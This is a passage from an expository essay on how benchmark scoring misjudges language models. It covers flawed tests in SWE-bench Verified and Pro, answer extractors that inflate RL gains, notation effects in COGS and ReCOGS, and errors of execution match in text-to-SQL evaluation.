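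The screening missed many flawed tasks. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers each reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow because they enforced details of one implementation. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for functions that the task did not describe. The other 5.1% had other problems.

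A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. Pylint includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a piece of code. The issue complains that pyreverse ignores Python's type hints and asks for them to appear in the diagram, for example as "a : String". The original developers added a function called `get_annotation` for this purpose, and one of the hidden test files imports it:

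```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions `get_annotation`. If a model solves the problem with a function called `read_type_hint`, or by extending an existing function, the test file fails to load with an import error because `get_annotation` doesn't exist. None of the tests in the file run, including any that would have checked the diagram.

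A reader can see from the error message that the function's name is an unstated convention, but not whether the patch works. To find that out, the reader has to run pyreverse on the example in the issue and see whether the type appears. If it doesn't, the failure is a real error whatever the function is called.

Tests that are too wide need a different label. They are a kind of wrong reference, because they grade a larger task than the one the model received, rather than requiring one of several acceptable answers. For a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the original change fixed three issues but the task description covers only one. OpenAI's models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

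Some models pass these tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had information about the parameter from Django's later versions. It had learned the convention from public code, much as a fine-tuned model learns one from a training set.

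### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI. It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and two reviews followed. One review, by agents with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). The other, by five engineers per task, found 249 (34.1%). The engineers assessed each task before they saw the automated analysis. They chose inadequate tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

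Scale AI has since repaired 391 of the benchmark's tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642 (Dan, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026). The repaired and discarded tasks make up 66% of the original set, but for 223 tasks the company changed only the grading files. Without these, the share is 35%, close to the engineers' figure in OpenAI's audit. In 141 tasks, the main defect was that the tests enforced a requirement the instruction did not state.

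Dan and colleagues had engineers check the flags raised in their audits. In the last round, language models and a human auditor flagged 200 tasks, and the engineers found that the complaint did not hold for 45 of them. When a repair changed an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text. The repair went ahead only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

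One repaired task concerns a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, models used the folder name and reported "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample". No system had solved the task before the repair, which added an instruction to remove the suffix. All five systems that tried the repaired task solved it.

These corrections came after some delay. A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, reports raising similar problems with the benchmark's maintainers and getting no reply. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published its overall finding on Pro but not its labels for individual tasks. Without the labels, outsiders can't rescore a model on the sound tasks or check OpenAI's judgments.

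### What an audit of failures misses

OpenAI chose its 138 tasks from Verified because o3 often failed them, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. The 59.4% should therefore not be applied to the other 362 tasks. If the engineers were right about all 82 tasks they judged flawed, at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed.

Aggarwal and Hu's language-model judges flagged 23% of the 500 tasks as having tests that go beyond the specification. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best public submissions had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions had solved. The judges caught 89% of the known flawed tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the known good ones, and borderline cases are probably harder to judge. Even so, the difference between 85% and 5% is much too large to come from their mistakes alone.

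The figure for SWE-Bench Pro has a milder form of the same problem. The engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks the filter had flagged, so the figure omits any flaws in the other 445.

An audit of failures also can't find wrong answers that were marked correct, because those are among the passes. The LessWrong audit sampled 100 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro, and the most common problem it found was that the tests were too lenient. Its author relied partly on Claude to read the tests, so the individual verdicts need checking, but a random sample could reveal both false acceptances and false rejections.

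For Verified, there are rough estimates in both directions. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests on flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% now passed. When they made the same model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, so some of the 61% surely comes from weaker tests letting bad patches through. Counting all the newly accepted patches as correct would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each of the 30 submissions, with a median of 45, or 9 points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper bound.

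They also report that another team strengthened Verified's tests and rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 submissions. By Aggarwal and Hu's figures, the average top submission solves about 75% of the tasks, so losing a fifth of its passes would lower its score by 15 points. If both estimates were right, a full correction would lower these submissions' scores. The stronger tests may have conventions of their own, which would make the 15 points too high. But someone who read only the failures would have raised the score by as much as 9 points without checking for patches that passed wrongly.

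### A worked example

Go back to the model that passed 600 of 1,000 items. Two readers sort the 100 failures and, after settling their disagreements, have these invented counts:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Answer not found | 5 |
| Equivalent answer | 7 |
| Unstated convention | 9 |
| Ambiguous question | 4 |
| Wrong reference | 5 |
| Real error | 70 |

So 30 of the 100 failures were correct answers. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions that works well even in small samples, gives a 95% range of 22% to 40% for the whole set of failures. (The range is slightly too wide, because the readers saw a quarter of all the failures.) Failures make up 40% of the items, so crediting the correct ones gives a score of

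0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.72,

with a range of 69% to 76%.

The readers then find that 8 of the 100 passes were wrong answers, with an interval of 4% to 15%. The corrected score is now

0.60 × (1 − 0.08) + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.672.

Combining the uncertainty from both samples gives a range of about 62% to 72%. The benchmark understated what the model can do on these items by 7 points, not the 12 estimated from the failures alone. If the evaluator does not credit the four ambiguous questions, the estimate falls by another 1.6 points. None of these ranges allows for mistakes by the readers, who may miss the same things even when they agree.

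We can also use the two samples to calculate r and a, which we could not get from the score alone. The model answered 67.2% of the items correctly, but the scorer rejected correct answers on 12% of all items, so the false-rejection rate r is 0.12/0.672, or about 18%. The model answered the other 32.8% incorrectly, and the scorer accepted incorrect answers on 4.8% of all items, so the false-acceptance rate a is 0.048/0.328, or about 15%.

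Unstated conventions explain only part of the correction. They caused 9 of the 100 failures, which is 3.6 points of the score (range about 2 to 6.5). If a rival trained on the benchmark led by 20 points, these conventions could explain at most a third of its lead.

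## Scoring the same outputs with a second answer extractor

In the worked example above, five of the 100 failures contained a correct answer that the extractor had missed. An evaluator who has stored the outputs can check every item for this problem by scoring the outputs with a second extractor, without running the model again. The check matters most when two models write their answers in different places, because their scores under the first extractor may differ even if their answers are equally accurate.

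### How an extractor works and fails

An answer extractor is usually a short program that searches a model's text for patterns, such as a letter after "the answer is". Many extractors for mathematics look for `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around a final answer.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The question asks for the average speed of a runner called Anna, and the right answer is option B, 5 m/s. Qwen2.5-7B ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A further-trained version of the model ends with "Anna's average speed is `\boxed{B}`." An extractor that reads only the contents of `\boxed{}` marks the first answer wrong and the second right.

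An extractor can also pick up the wrong part of the text. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. Their first scorer took the last option mentioned in a response as the answer, so a model lost marks if it answered and then explained why the other options were wrong. On one set of questions, this gave the fine-tuned model a false lead of 29.8 points, which disappeared when the scorer checked the requested answer line first. The scorer also rejected five correct answers because it misread Greek numbers, which use a point to separate thousands. For example, it parsed 17.500 (seventeen thousand five hundred) as 17.5.

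Extractors can also cause wrong answers to be marked correct. One extractor in Lyu's study returns the whole response if it finds no boxed answer, and the scorer compares only the first character with the correct letter. A response that begins with the word "Answer" therefore counts as option A.

Some evaluations need no extractor. The default MMLU task in lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program, scores the model on whichever of the four options it gives the highest probability.

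### Format gain and format share

Lyu studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems, mostly in mathematics and code, and a program rewards it for correct answers. Researchers often test the trained model on other subjects too. A higher score there may only mean that the model has learned to put its answers in the box where the answer extractor looks for them, though researchers often treat it as a sign that the model's new skill transfers.

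To separate the two, Lyu scores the same stored outputs twice, once with an extractor h copied from public code and once with a *fixed extractor* f, which accepts an answer in the box or in the text. If A(m, x) is the accuracy of model m according to extractor x, then

reported gain = A(trained, h) − A(base, h)

fixed-extractor gain = A(trained, f) − A(base, f)

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain

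format share = format gain / reported gain.

On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, training raised the measured accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 30.6 points with an extractor that reads only the box, and by 9.8 points with the fixed extractor on the same outputs. The format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, and the format share is 20.8/30.6, or 68%.

The format gain is related to the false-rejection rate r. Suppose that f makes no mistakes and that h makes only false rejections. With c again as the share of questions that a model answers correctly, the format gain is

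c(base) × r(base) − c(trained) × r(trained).

The format gain therefore measures how many more correct answers extractor h misses from the base model than from the trained one. If h misses the same number from both, the format gain is zero, even though both scores are too low.

### Lyu's experiment

Lyu tested seven pairs of models, each a public base model and a successor trained directly from it by reinforcement learning. The main result uses 500 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics and code: ARC-Challenge, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options). Every model answered every question under two prompts. One asked for a single letter inside `\boxed{}`, and the other added no request about format.

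Four of the copied extractors can read multiple-choice answers. The fixed extractor looks for a letter in the box, then after "the answer is", then after "Answer:", then on a line of its own, and finally after "option" or "choice". If it finds no letter, the answer counts as wrong.

A *comparison* here is one pair of models on one benchmark, under one prompt, scored by one copied extractor. Lyu kept only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, because a share of a near-zero gain means little. The fixed extractor also had to find an answer in at least half of each model's outputs, and the two models' rates could differ by no more than 20 percentage points. These rules left 46 comparisons from four pairs, all with base models of about 7 billion parameters.

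### Most of the reported gain was format gain

Across the 46 comparisons, the average gain was 22.5 points with the copied extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor. Lyu adds up the gains before dividing, so small gains carry little weight. This gives a format share of 82%, with a 95% range of 77% to 87%. Keeping only clear gains raises this figure somewhat, because some of those gains will be large partly because of extractor errors. When Lyu included every comparison with a non-zero reported gain, the share was 75%.

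The cause is how often the models boxed their answers. Where the fixed extractor found an answer, the base models had used a box 29.5% of the time and the trained models 66.9%. But on two sets of mathematics problems, both kinds of model boxed nearly all their answers, and the extractors that read only the box showed almost no format gain.

It matters whether the prompt had asked for the box. If it had not, the box was a convention, and the base model's unboxed answers were falsely rejected. If it had, the base model failed to follow an instruction, and the trained model's improvement was real, though it had nothing to do with science or history. The share was 86% without the request and 79% with it. (For two of the four pairs, a default system message asked for a box even when the prompt didn't.)

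The fixed extractor might itself have produced the result, so Lyu had two language models read 2,720 of the responses, with a third to settle disagreements. The models reported only which option each response chose, and they did not see the correct answer. The format share was 77%, with a range of 70% to 85%, when the responses were scored from these reports. Where the fixed extractor had found a letter, the models reported the same one 98.6% of the time. They also found answers in about a tenth of the responses where it had found none.

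This supports the main result well, although the sample is too small to show whether 77% and 82% really differ. All three readers were Claude models, and no person has checked the responses. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese et al., 2025), which Lyu cites, found that rule-based extractors often underestimate models on multiple-choice questions, but that extractors built on language models also make systematic errors.

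### Different extractors, different gains

These are the gains that each extractor reports on the 500 ARC-Challenge questions, always from the same two sets of outputs:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Reported gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | The last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box, or else the whole response | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | The box, then set phrases in the text | +9.8 |
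| Qwen2.5-Math | The box, then letters anywhere in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Across all pairs, benchmarks and prompts in the study, the highest and lowest gains reported for the same outputs differed by a median of 15 points. Part of this spread comes from using extractors with prompts they were not written for. The simple-evals extractor looks for an "Answer:" line, but Lyu's prompts, unlike the simple-evals prompt, did not instruct the model to write one. Without the simple-evals extractors, the median was about 10 points.

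The fixed extractor can also miss answers. In the ARC-Challenge example, it found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 outputs, compared with 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct option, often because the model had written it on a line of its own. With that extractor, the base model scored 87.0% and the trained model 88.0%. If these scores are right, 29.6 of the 30.6 points were format gain, or about 97% instead of 68%. The language-model readers also found the two models equally accurate on a sample of 80 of these questions.

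### Where the 82% does not apply

All four pairs come from the SimpleRL family of releases, and the three built on Qwen models account for nearly all of the reported gain. The figure also depends heavily on which extractors Lyu chose. Two extractors that follow the same last-box rule account for 89% of the total reported gain, and their format shares are 85% and 83%. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also takes letters from the text, has a format share of 56%.

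A different prompt can change the result even more. In an earlier trial on MMLU with one of the same pairs, Lyu put the request for a box in the system message, and the format share was only 31%. The base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs, compared with 24% for the trained model. When the fixed extractor found an answer, the two models were about equally accurate (55.8% and 56.7%). Most of the remaining gain therefore came from the trained model giving a readable answer more often, which is useful to users but isn't evidence of better knowledge.

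According to Lyu, *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua et al., 2025) had already shown that much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompts came from rough scoring methods, such as rigid matching of extracted answers.

Lyu also tested a larger pair, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters and a successor trained with a different method called DAPO. The format share was 2% (range −19% to 20%). Before generating the outputs, Lyu had said that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main result to models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. One pair can't show whether size, training method or something else caused the difference.

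Even the 2% should be treated with caution, because seven of the nine comparisons behind it used the prompt without a format request. Under that prompt, the MATH extractor found an answer in at most 3% of the base model's outputs and 12% to 19% of the trained model's. The gains it measured were about the right size even though it missed most of both models' answers. The prompt that asked for a box gives better evidence. The base model used a box in 99% of its outputs, and the copied extractors measured a gain of 6.4 points, compared with 5.8 for the fixed extractor.

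Lyu did not reproduce any published result, so the 82% can't be subtracted from the gains in other papers. For one of the pairs, the SimpleRL-Zoo paper reports MMLU scores of 38.0% before training and 56.6% after. Lyu's fixed extractor gives 53.6% and 57.4%, but on different questions and with a different prompt and sampling. The two sets of results differ by about 16 points before training and by less than one point after. A published evaluation that missed many of the base model's answers would produce this pattern, but the other differences between the two set-ups could also explain it.

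### Under-read baselines

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu had raised this suspicion about other papers in a 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained model than its developers or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored below those higher scores for the untrained one. They suggest that changes to the prompt, answer parsing, sampling settings and output limit could produce much of the improvement without any training.

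*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven, reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Their untrained model scored about 49%, but Chandak and colleagues cite about 64%. Against the higher baseline, random rewards would have added only about 6 or 7 points.

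That subtraction may understate the paper's gain, since a better evaluation might also have raised the trained model's score. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without rerunning the models, so their essay shows that the size of these gains is uncertain but doesn't establish what it was. Measuring the gains would require scoring both models' outputs in the same way, which is why they ask researchers to release the outputs for each question along with the models.

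Another of the seven, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), reports a particularly suspicious baseline of 3.2% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The score rose to 43.6% after training on a single problem. When Lyu ran the same base model on other questions, it reached the length limit on 98.7% of them, and the fixed extractor found an answer in only 6.7% of its multiple-choice outputs. Much of the 40-point gain may therefore have come from learning to stop and state an answer. This is a guess, because the two studies used different prompts and limits, but checking the stored outputs could confirm or refute it.

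*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, discusses differing baselines, though not as a direct reply to the essay. It reports that the team's findings held across several prompts, and that a prompt of meaningless filler text raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points compared with Qwen's default prompt. The prompt's effect makes it hard to call any one baseline correct. It also supports the essay's main complaint, because changing the prompt alone raised the score nearly as much as training with random rewards.

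In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues say that large gains on Qwen models can arise even from random rewards "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Missed answers are only one possible reason for these gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such rewards, considers the question open and lists other possible reasons, including that training may strengthen a useful habit of reasoning in code and that the model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A second extractor would not detect memorised answers, since they would be scored as correct with either extractor.

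### A gap that disappeared with a new prompt

A second extractor cannot show whether a low score reflects capability when the requested format has changed what the model writes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos first found that all 12 of their fine-tuned models did worse than the base model on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. This suggested that learning to reason in Greek had made the models forget something. They withdrew that claim after asking the same 300 questions with a prompt that requested only a letter, because the fine-tuned models then scored 1.7 points higher than the base model.

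Withdrawing the claim was right, but the fine-tuned models' lead of 1.7 points, about five answers out of 300, is too small to show that they are better. The new prompt also stopped the models from reasoning at length, so we can't tell whether the original scorer had misread their answers or long reasoning had led them to worse ones. A letter-only prompt can also lower scores itself. On logic questions, it cut the base model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

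### What to report

Researchers who publish a score should name the extractor, its version and the prompt used with it. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) do some of this for a new training method in *R3L*. They say that their models had to put answers between special tags, and warn that the scores can therefore be lower than published scores for boxed answers.

Evaluators should report the *extraction rate*, the share of a model's outputs in which the extractor finds an answer, separately for each model. On Lyu's multiple-choice questions, the rate for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B was 6% with the simple-evals extractor, 31% with MATH's and 92% with Qwen2.5-Math's. Evaluators can measure this rate before training anything, and a low rate means the baseline score may be too low. A high rate is less informative, because an extractor that guesses will nearly always find something.

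Outputs without a readable answer should count as wrong. Dropping them may inflate the score of a model that fails to finish on hard questions. One of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's fine-tuned models scored 83.3% on mathematics in Greek, against 92.9% for its base model. On only the outputs that included the requested answer line, the two scored 95.8% and 96.0%. The smaller difference suggests that format caused much of the gap, but the fine-tuned model omitted the line on 18% of the questions, and those may have been harder than the rest.

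The evaluator should also score the same outputs with a second extractor that accepts the answer forms both models use, publish the results, and read a sample of the outputs on which the two extractors disagree or find nothing. In the ARC-Challenge example, the fixed extractor found an answer in 88.8% of the base model's outputs and 98.6% of the trained model's. That difference would have led an evaluator to the 56 unread answers, most of which were correct.

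## Accepting equivalent answers instead of one written form

A scorer can find a model's answer and still reject it because the reference expresses the same thing differently. This caused 7 of the 100 failures in the worked example above. An evaluator can look for such cases by comparing the meanings of the two answers, without generating new outputs. Even if the score hardly changes, the notation may still be lowering it, because notation can also affect what a model learns in training. To check this, the evaluator has to rewrite the references in an equivalent notation and retrain the models. The history of the COGS benchmark shows why retraining can matter more than rescoring.

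### COGS and its impossible test splits

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, tested whether neural networks can interpret sentences that combine familiar words and structures in new ways. The model has to turn an English sentence into a logical formula. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula has four parts, in this order, with a semicolon after the first and AND between the others:

| Part of the formula | Meaning |
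|---|---|
| `*cake(x_4)` | x_4 is the cake (the asterisk stands for "the") |
| `hedgehog(x_1)` | x_1 is a hedgehog |
| `eat.agent(x_2, x_1)` | x_2 is an eating event, and the hedgehog is its agent |
| `eat.theme(x_2, x_4)` | The cake is the event's theme, the thing that the agent eats |

By convention, the number in each variable is the position of a word in the sentence, counting from zero. The formula would mean the same with x_7 in place of x_1 throughout, or with the parts joined by AND in another order. But Kim and Linzen scored answers by exact match, so a model had to reproduce the same numbers and the same order of parts.

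All 24,155 training examples follow the conventions, so the models had ample opportunity to learn them. Small Transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) and LSTMs (an older kind that reads one word at a time) scored 96% to 99% on an in-distribution test set, but averaged 16% to 35% on 21,000 sentences of 21 new types.

Eighteen of these types put a familiar word in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as an object when training had shown it only as a subject. The other three use new structures. In one, a prepositional phrase modifies the subject ("The cake on the table burned"), although in training such phrases modify only objects. In the other two, clauses or prepositional phrases nest 3 to 12 levels deep, compared with at most two in training. Scores on these three types were at or near zero, and Kim and Linzen concluded that the task was beyond the models they tested.

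### What happened when the notation changed

Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, argued that this conclusion was hasty. Part of the original gap had nothing to do with the formulas: they cite a 2021 study that raised overall accuracy from 35% to 81%, largely by training for longer and changing how the model represents word positions. The three structural splits stayed near zero, however. Wu and colleagues then changed the formulas and training sentences, and trained small models from scratch 20 times for each version. These are the average scores before and after some of the changes:

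| Change | Test split | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "x" and "_" | Name seen only as a subject, now an object | 74.4 → 91.9 | 5.3 → 5.1 |
| Remove "x" and "_" | Name seen only on its own, now an object | 62.4 → 81.1 | 21.9 → 18.1 |
| Move some objects to the front | Modified subject | 0.0 → 18.6 | 0.0 → 8.1 |
| Move some objects and add "um" | Modified subject | 0.0 → 20.5 | 0.0 → 8.7 |
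| Add participle phrases with their own symbol | Modified subject | 0.0 → 24.7 | 0.0 → 54.9 |
| Add participle phrases that share a symbol with prepositional phrases | Modified subject | 0.0 → 82.7 | 0.0 → 88.7 |

The models write "x_4" as three symbols, and the first two carry no information. In the training formulas, "x" follows a comma 44,846 times, compared with 4,279 times for "Emma", the most common name. A model that should write a name after a comma is therefore strongly biased towards "x". Removing the two symbols helped the Transformer considerably. The LSTM did no better on the two splits in the table, but its score on a third rose from 69.0% to 88.1% when Wu and colleagues also removed the brackets. These deletions alone did not significantly change scores on the structural splits.

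Deeper nesting also makes sentences longer, so the test formulas contained variable numbers and word positions that the training examples never reached. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones and renumbered the variables, without adding deeper nesting. Both kinds of model then did far better on the nested splits than the best earlier systems, which had scored 25% on clauses and 35% on prepositional phrases. This change removed a real difficulty as well as a convention, because a user with long sentences would care about failures on length. The experiment does show that depth itself was not the main obstacle.

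The results for modified subjects are harder to interpret. In training, prepositional phrases modify only objects, which usually come late in a sentence, so the variables for these phrases nearly always have high numbers. In "The cake on the table burned", where the phrase modifies the subject, the numbers should be low. Wu and colleagues moved some objects to the front, as in "The cake on the plate Noah ate", and added "um" to some sentences, which changes the numbers but not the meaning. The Transformer's score rose from zero to about 20%.

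The much larger gains came from adding sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". Wu and colleagues take these gains as evidence that the numbering caused most of the failure, but the added sentences show the model subjects with modifiers, which is very close to what the split tests. The 20% is safer evidence, and it suggests that the numbering made the split impossible but was not the only source of difficulty. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the split may also be unfair. Many languages treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner could reasonably infer from the training set that prepositional phrases modify only objects.

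Scoring by meaning, without retraining the models, would have changed almost none of the failures on nested sentences into passes. Kim and Linzen found that only 0.5% of the errors were formulas with the right structure and wrong numbers. In 90.3% of the errors, the model had stopped writing too early. The notation lowered these scores by changing what the models learned, and it caused very few correct answers to be marked wrong. Someone who had only replaced the scorer would have concluded that the notation didn't matter.

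### A simpler format that changes the meaning

In 2022, another team had proposed a version of COGS without variables, and models scored much higher on it. Wu and colleagues found that the new formulas do not always mean the same as the old ones. For "A zebra needs to walk", the format gives:

```
need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))
```

The formula doesn't link the two zebras, so it means "a zebra needs a zebra to walk". If one zebra needs another to walk, but no zebra needs to walk, the formula is true and the sentence is false. The original notation avoids this problem by using the same variable for the zebra that needs and the zebra that walks.

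Some of the improvement on this version was therefore illusory, because the format removes the difficult task of tracking which entity is which. Simplified formats are still used. *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* (2025) includes one called COGS-QL, on the grounds that simpler outputs focus the task on compositional skill. That may be true for many sentences, but a high score in such a format is weak evidence about sentences like the one about the zebra.

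### What stayed hard after the repair

For their revised benchmark, also called ReCOGS, Wu and colleagues removed the redundant symbols, added the longer examples, moved some objects and inserted "um", but left out the participle phrases. They replaced the position numbers with random ones and changed the scorer to *semantic exact match*, which ignores the order of the parts and accepts any consistent renaming of variables. For example, "table(46) AND sturdy(46)" matches "table(1) AND sturdy(1)", but "table(46) AND sturdy(7)" doesn't, because the sturdy thing may no longer be the table.

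Models still scored nearly 100% on the in-distribution test set but did poorly on the new types. On modified subjects, the LSTM averaged 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%. Scores rose considerably when Wu and colleagues restored the position numbers, so the old convention had also made the task easier, because models could copy a word's position instead of tracking what each variable stood for.

Later work suggests that the remaining errors are failures to generalise and not effects of the notation. In *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, Bruns (2025) wrote a program by hand in a language whose operations correspond to those of a Transformer. On the version with position numbers, the program scored 92.2% on modified subjects and 100% on every other split. A Transformer trained in the usual way averaged 19.7%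 on modified subjects. Many of its mistakes attach the verb to the wrong noun, as if the table had burned instead of the cake, which would be wrong in any notation. So the architecture can express a good solution, but ordinary training on these examples doesn't produce it.

The survey *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) concludes that it is hard to infer anything about systematic generalisation from a COGS score, whether high or low. SLOG, a successor to COGS, adopts the ReCOGS changes and adds 17 types of new structure. According to *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026), a parser that combines a neural network with hand-written rules had reached 70.8% on SLOG. But some papers still use the original COGS formulas, for instance *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026).

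### Comparing database queries

For database queries, execution match already accepts different wordings of the same query, but it makes errors of its own. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *FLEX*, illustrate them with the question "Who has the highest score?" The reference is:

```
SELECT fname, lname FROM student
ORDER BY score DESC LIMIT 1
```

It returns "Emily, Carter". So does this query:

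```
SELECT fname, lname FROM student
WHERE age < 19
ORDER BY score DESC LIMIT 1
```

Execution match falsely accepts the query with the wrong age condition because the database happens to contain no students older than 18. It can also falsely reject two good queries. One returns the surname first, as "Carter, Emily", which counts as a different result under strict comparison. The other selects everyone with the maximum score and returns both Emily Carter and Liam Thompson, who are tied. This is a better answer than the reference, but it can be rejected because it has an extra row.

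Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database. No algorithm can decide this for all queries, so Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, approximated equivalence by comparing the results of each pair on several databases. For each reference query in Spider, an older text-to-SQL benchmark, they made an average of 94 near-copies with one change each, such as "> 34" for ">= 34". They then generated 1,000 random databases and kept a small set that distinguished the reference from its near-copies. A single database failed to distinguish 5% of the near-copies, compared with fewer than 1% for all 1,000 together.

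Spider's official scorer at the time compared the clauses of the predicted and reference queries without running them. Measured against Zhong and colleagues' new test, the scorer's false-rejection rate averaged 2.5% over 21 submitted systems and reached 8.1% for one of them. Zhong and colleagues read 100 of the queries on which the two methods disagreed and found that their own method was right every time.

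Adding databases can only turn acceptances into rejections. It would expose the age-condition error as soon as one database had a high-scoring 20-year-old, but it would never get the query that handles ties accepted, because that query does differ from the reference. Ignoring column order would get the query with the surname first accepted, but it could also let wrong answers through. If a question asks which team beat which, swapping the columns reverses the answer.

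*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025), a newer method, searches directly for a database on which two queries give different results. It translates the queries into a logical problem that has a solution only if such a database exists with at most five rows per table. Rechecking the queries that had passed execution match on BIRD's development set this way lowered the scores of ten systems by 10 to 14 points. The top system dropped from 71.3% to 57.8% and from first place to fourth.

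Only part of the fall came from false acceptances. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the top system's separated queries and found that the system was wrong in only 26% of them. In 10% the question was ambiguous, and in most of the others the reference was faulty. If the sample is representative, only 3 or 4 of the 13.5 points were real errors by the system, though with 50 queries the range is about 2 to 5. One of the ambiguous questions asks how many male patients with a certain disease had tests in a given period. One query counts patients and the other counts examinations, and both return 2 on BIRD's database.

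Execution match works particularly poorly for queries that call a language model as they run, because their results can vary between runs. In small tests on two systems that run such queries, *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) found that execution match accepted only 36% and 25% of the valid queries.

### How often execution match disagrees with experts

*ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collected expert judgments on 585 queries that several systems had written for Spider and BIRD. Two experts judged each query, and the study kept only those on which both agreed. Execution match agreed with the experts on 55.9% of the queries (kappa 0.26). Agreement was 69.6% on BIRD and 39.0% on Spider.

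Pei and colleagues report accuracy, kappa and F1 score, which are enough to work out the underlying counts. The experts accepted 426 queries, and execution match rejected 255 of them, so its false-rejection rate r was 60%. The experts rejected the other 159, and execution match accepted 3 of those, so its false-acceptance rate a was 2%.

This 60% is almost certainly too high an estimate for ordinary use. Execution match accepted only 30% of the 585 queries, but the same systems score roughly 49% to 72% on BIRD Mini-Dev by that measure. The sample must therefore contain unusually many mismatches, and the paper doesn't explain how the team drew it. Leaving out the queries on which the experts disagreed probably also removed the hardest cases.

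Kim and colleagues found a different balance of errors. They randomly chose 100 BIRD queries whose results matched the reference query's and 100 whose results did not, and three experts judged all 200. The experts considered 21 of the matches wrong and 17 of the mismatches right. By contrast, Pei and colleagues' counts imply that their experts judged only 3 of 174 matches wrong.

The two groups seem to have treated accidental matches differently. In one case Pei and colleagues discuss, a query counts loans where the question asks for accounts. Their experts accepted it, although it returns the right number only because no account in the database currently has two such loans. Kim and colleagues classify a correct result from the wrong logic as an error. An evaluator measuring r and a has to decide whether to accept such matches before judging starts, since the choice could change the value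 of a severalfold.

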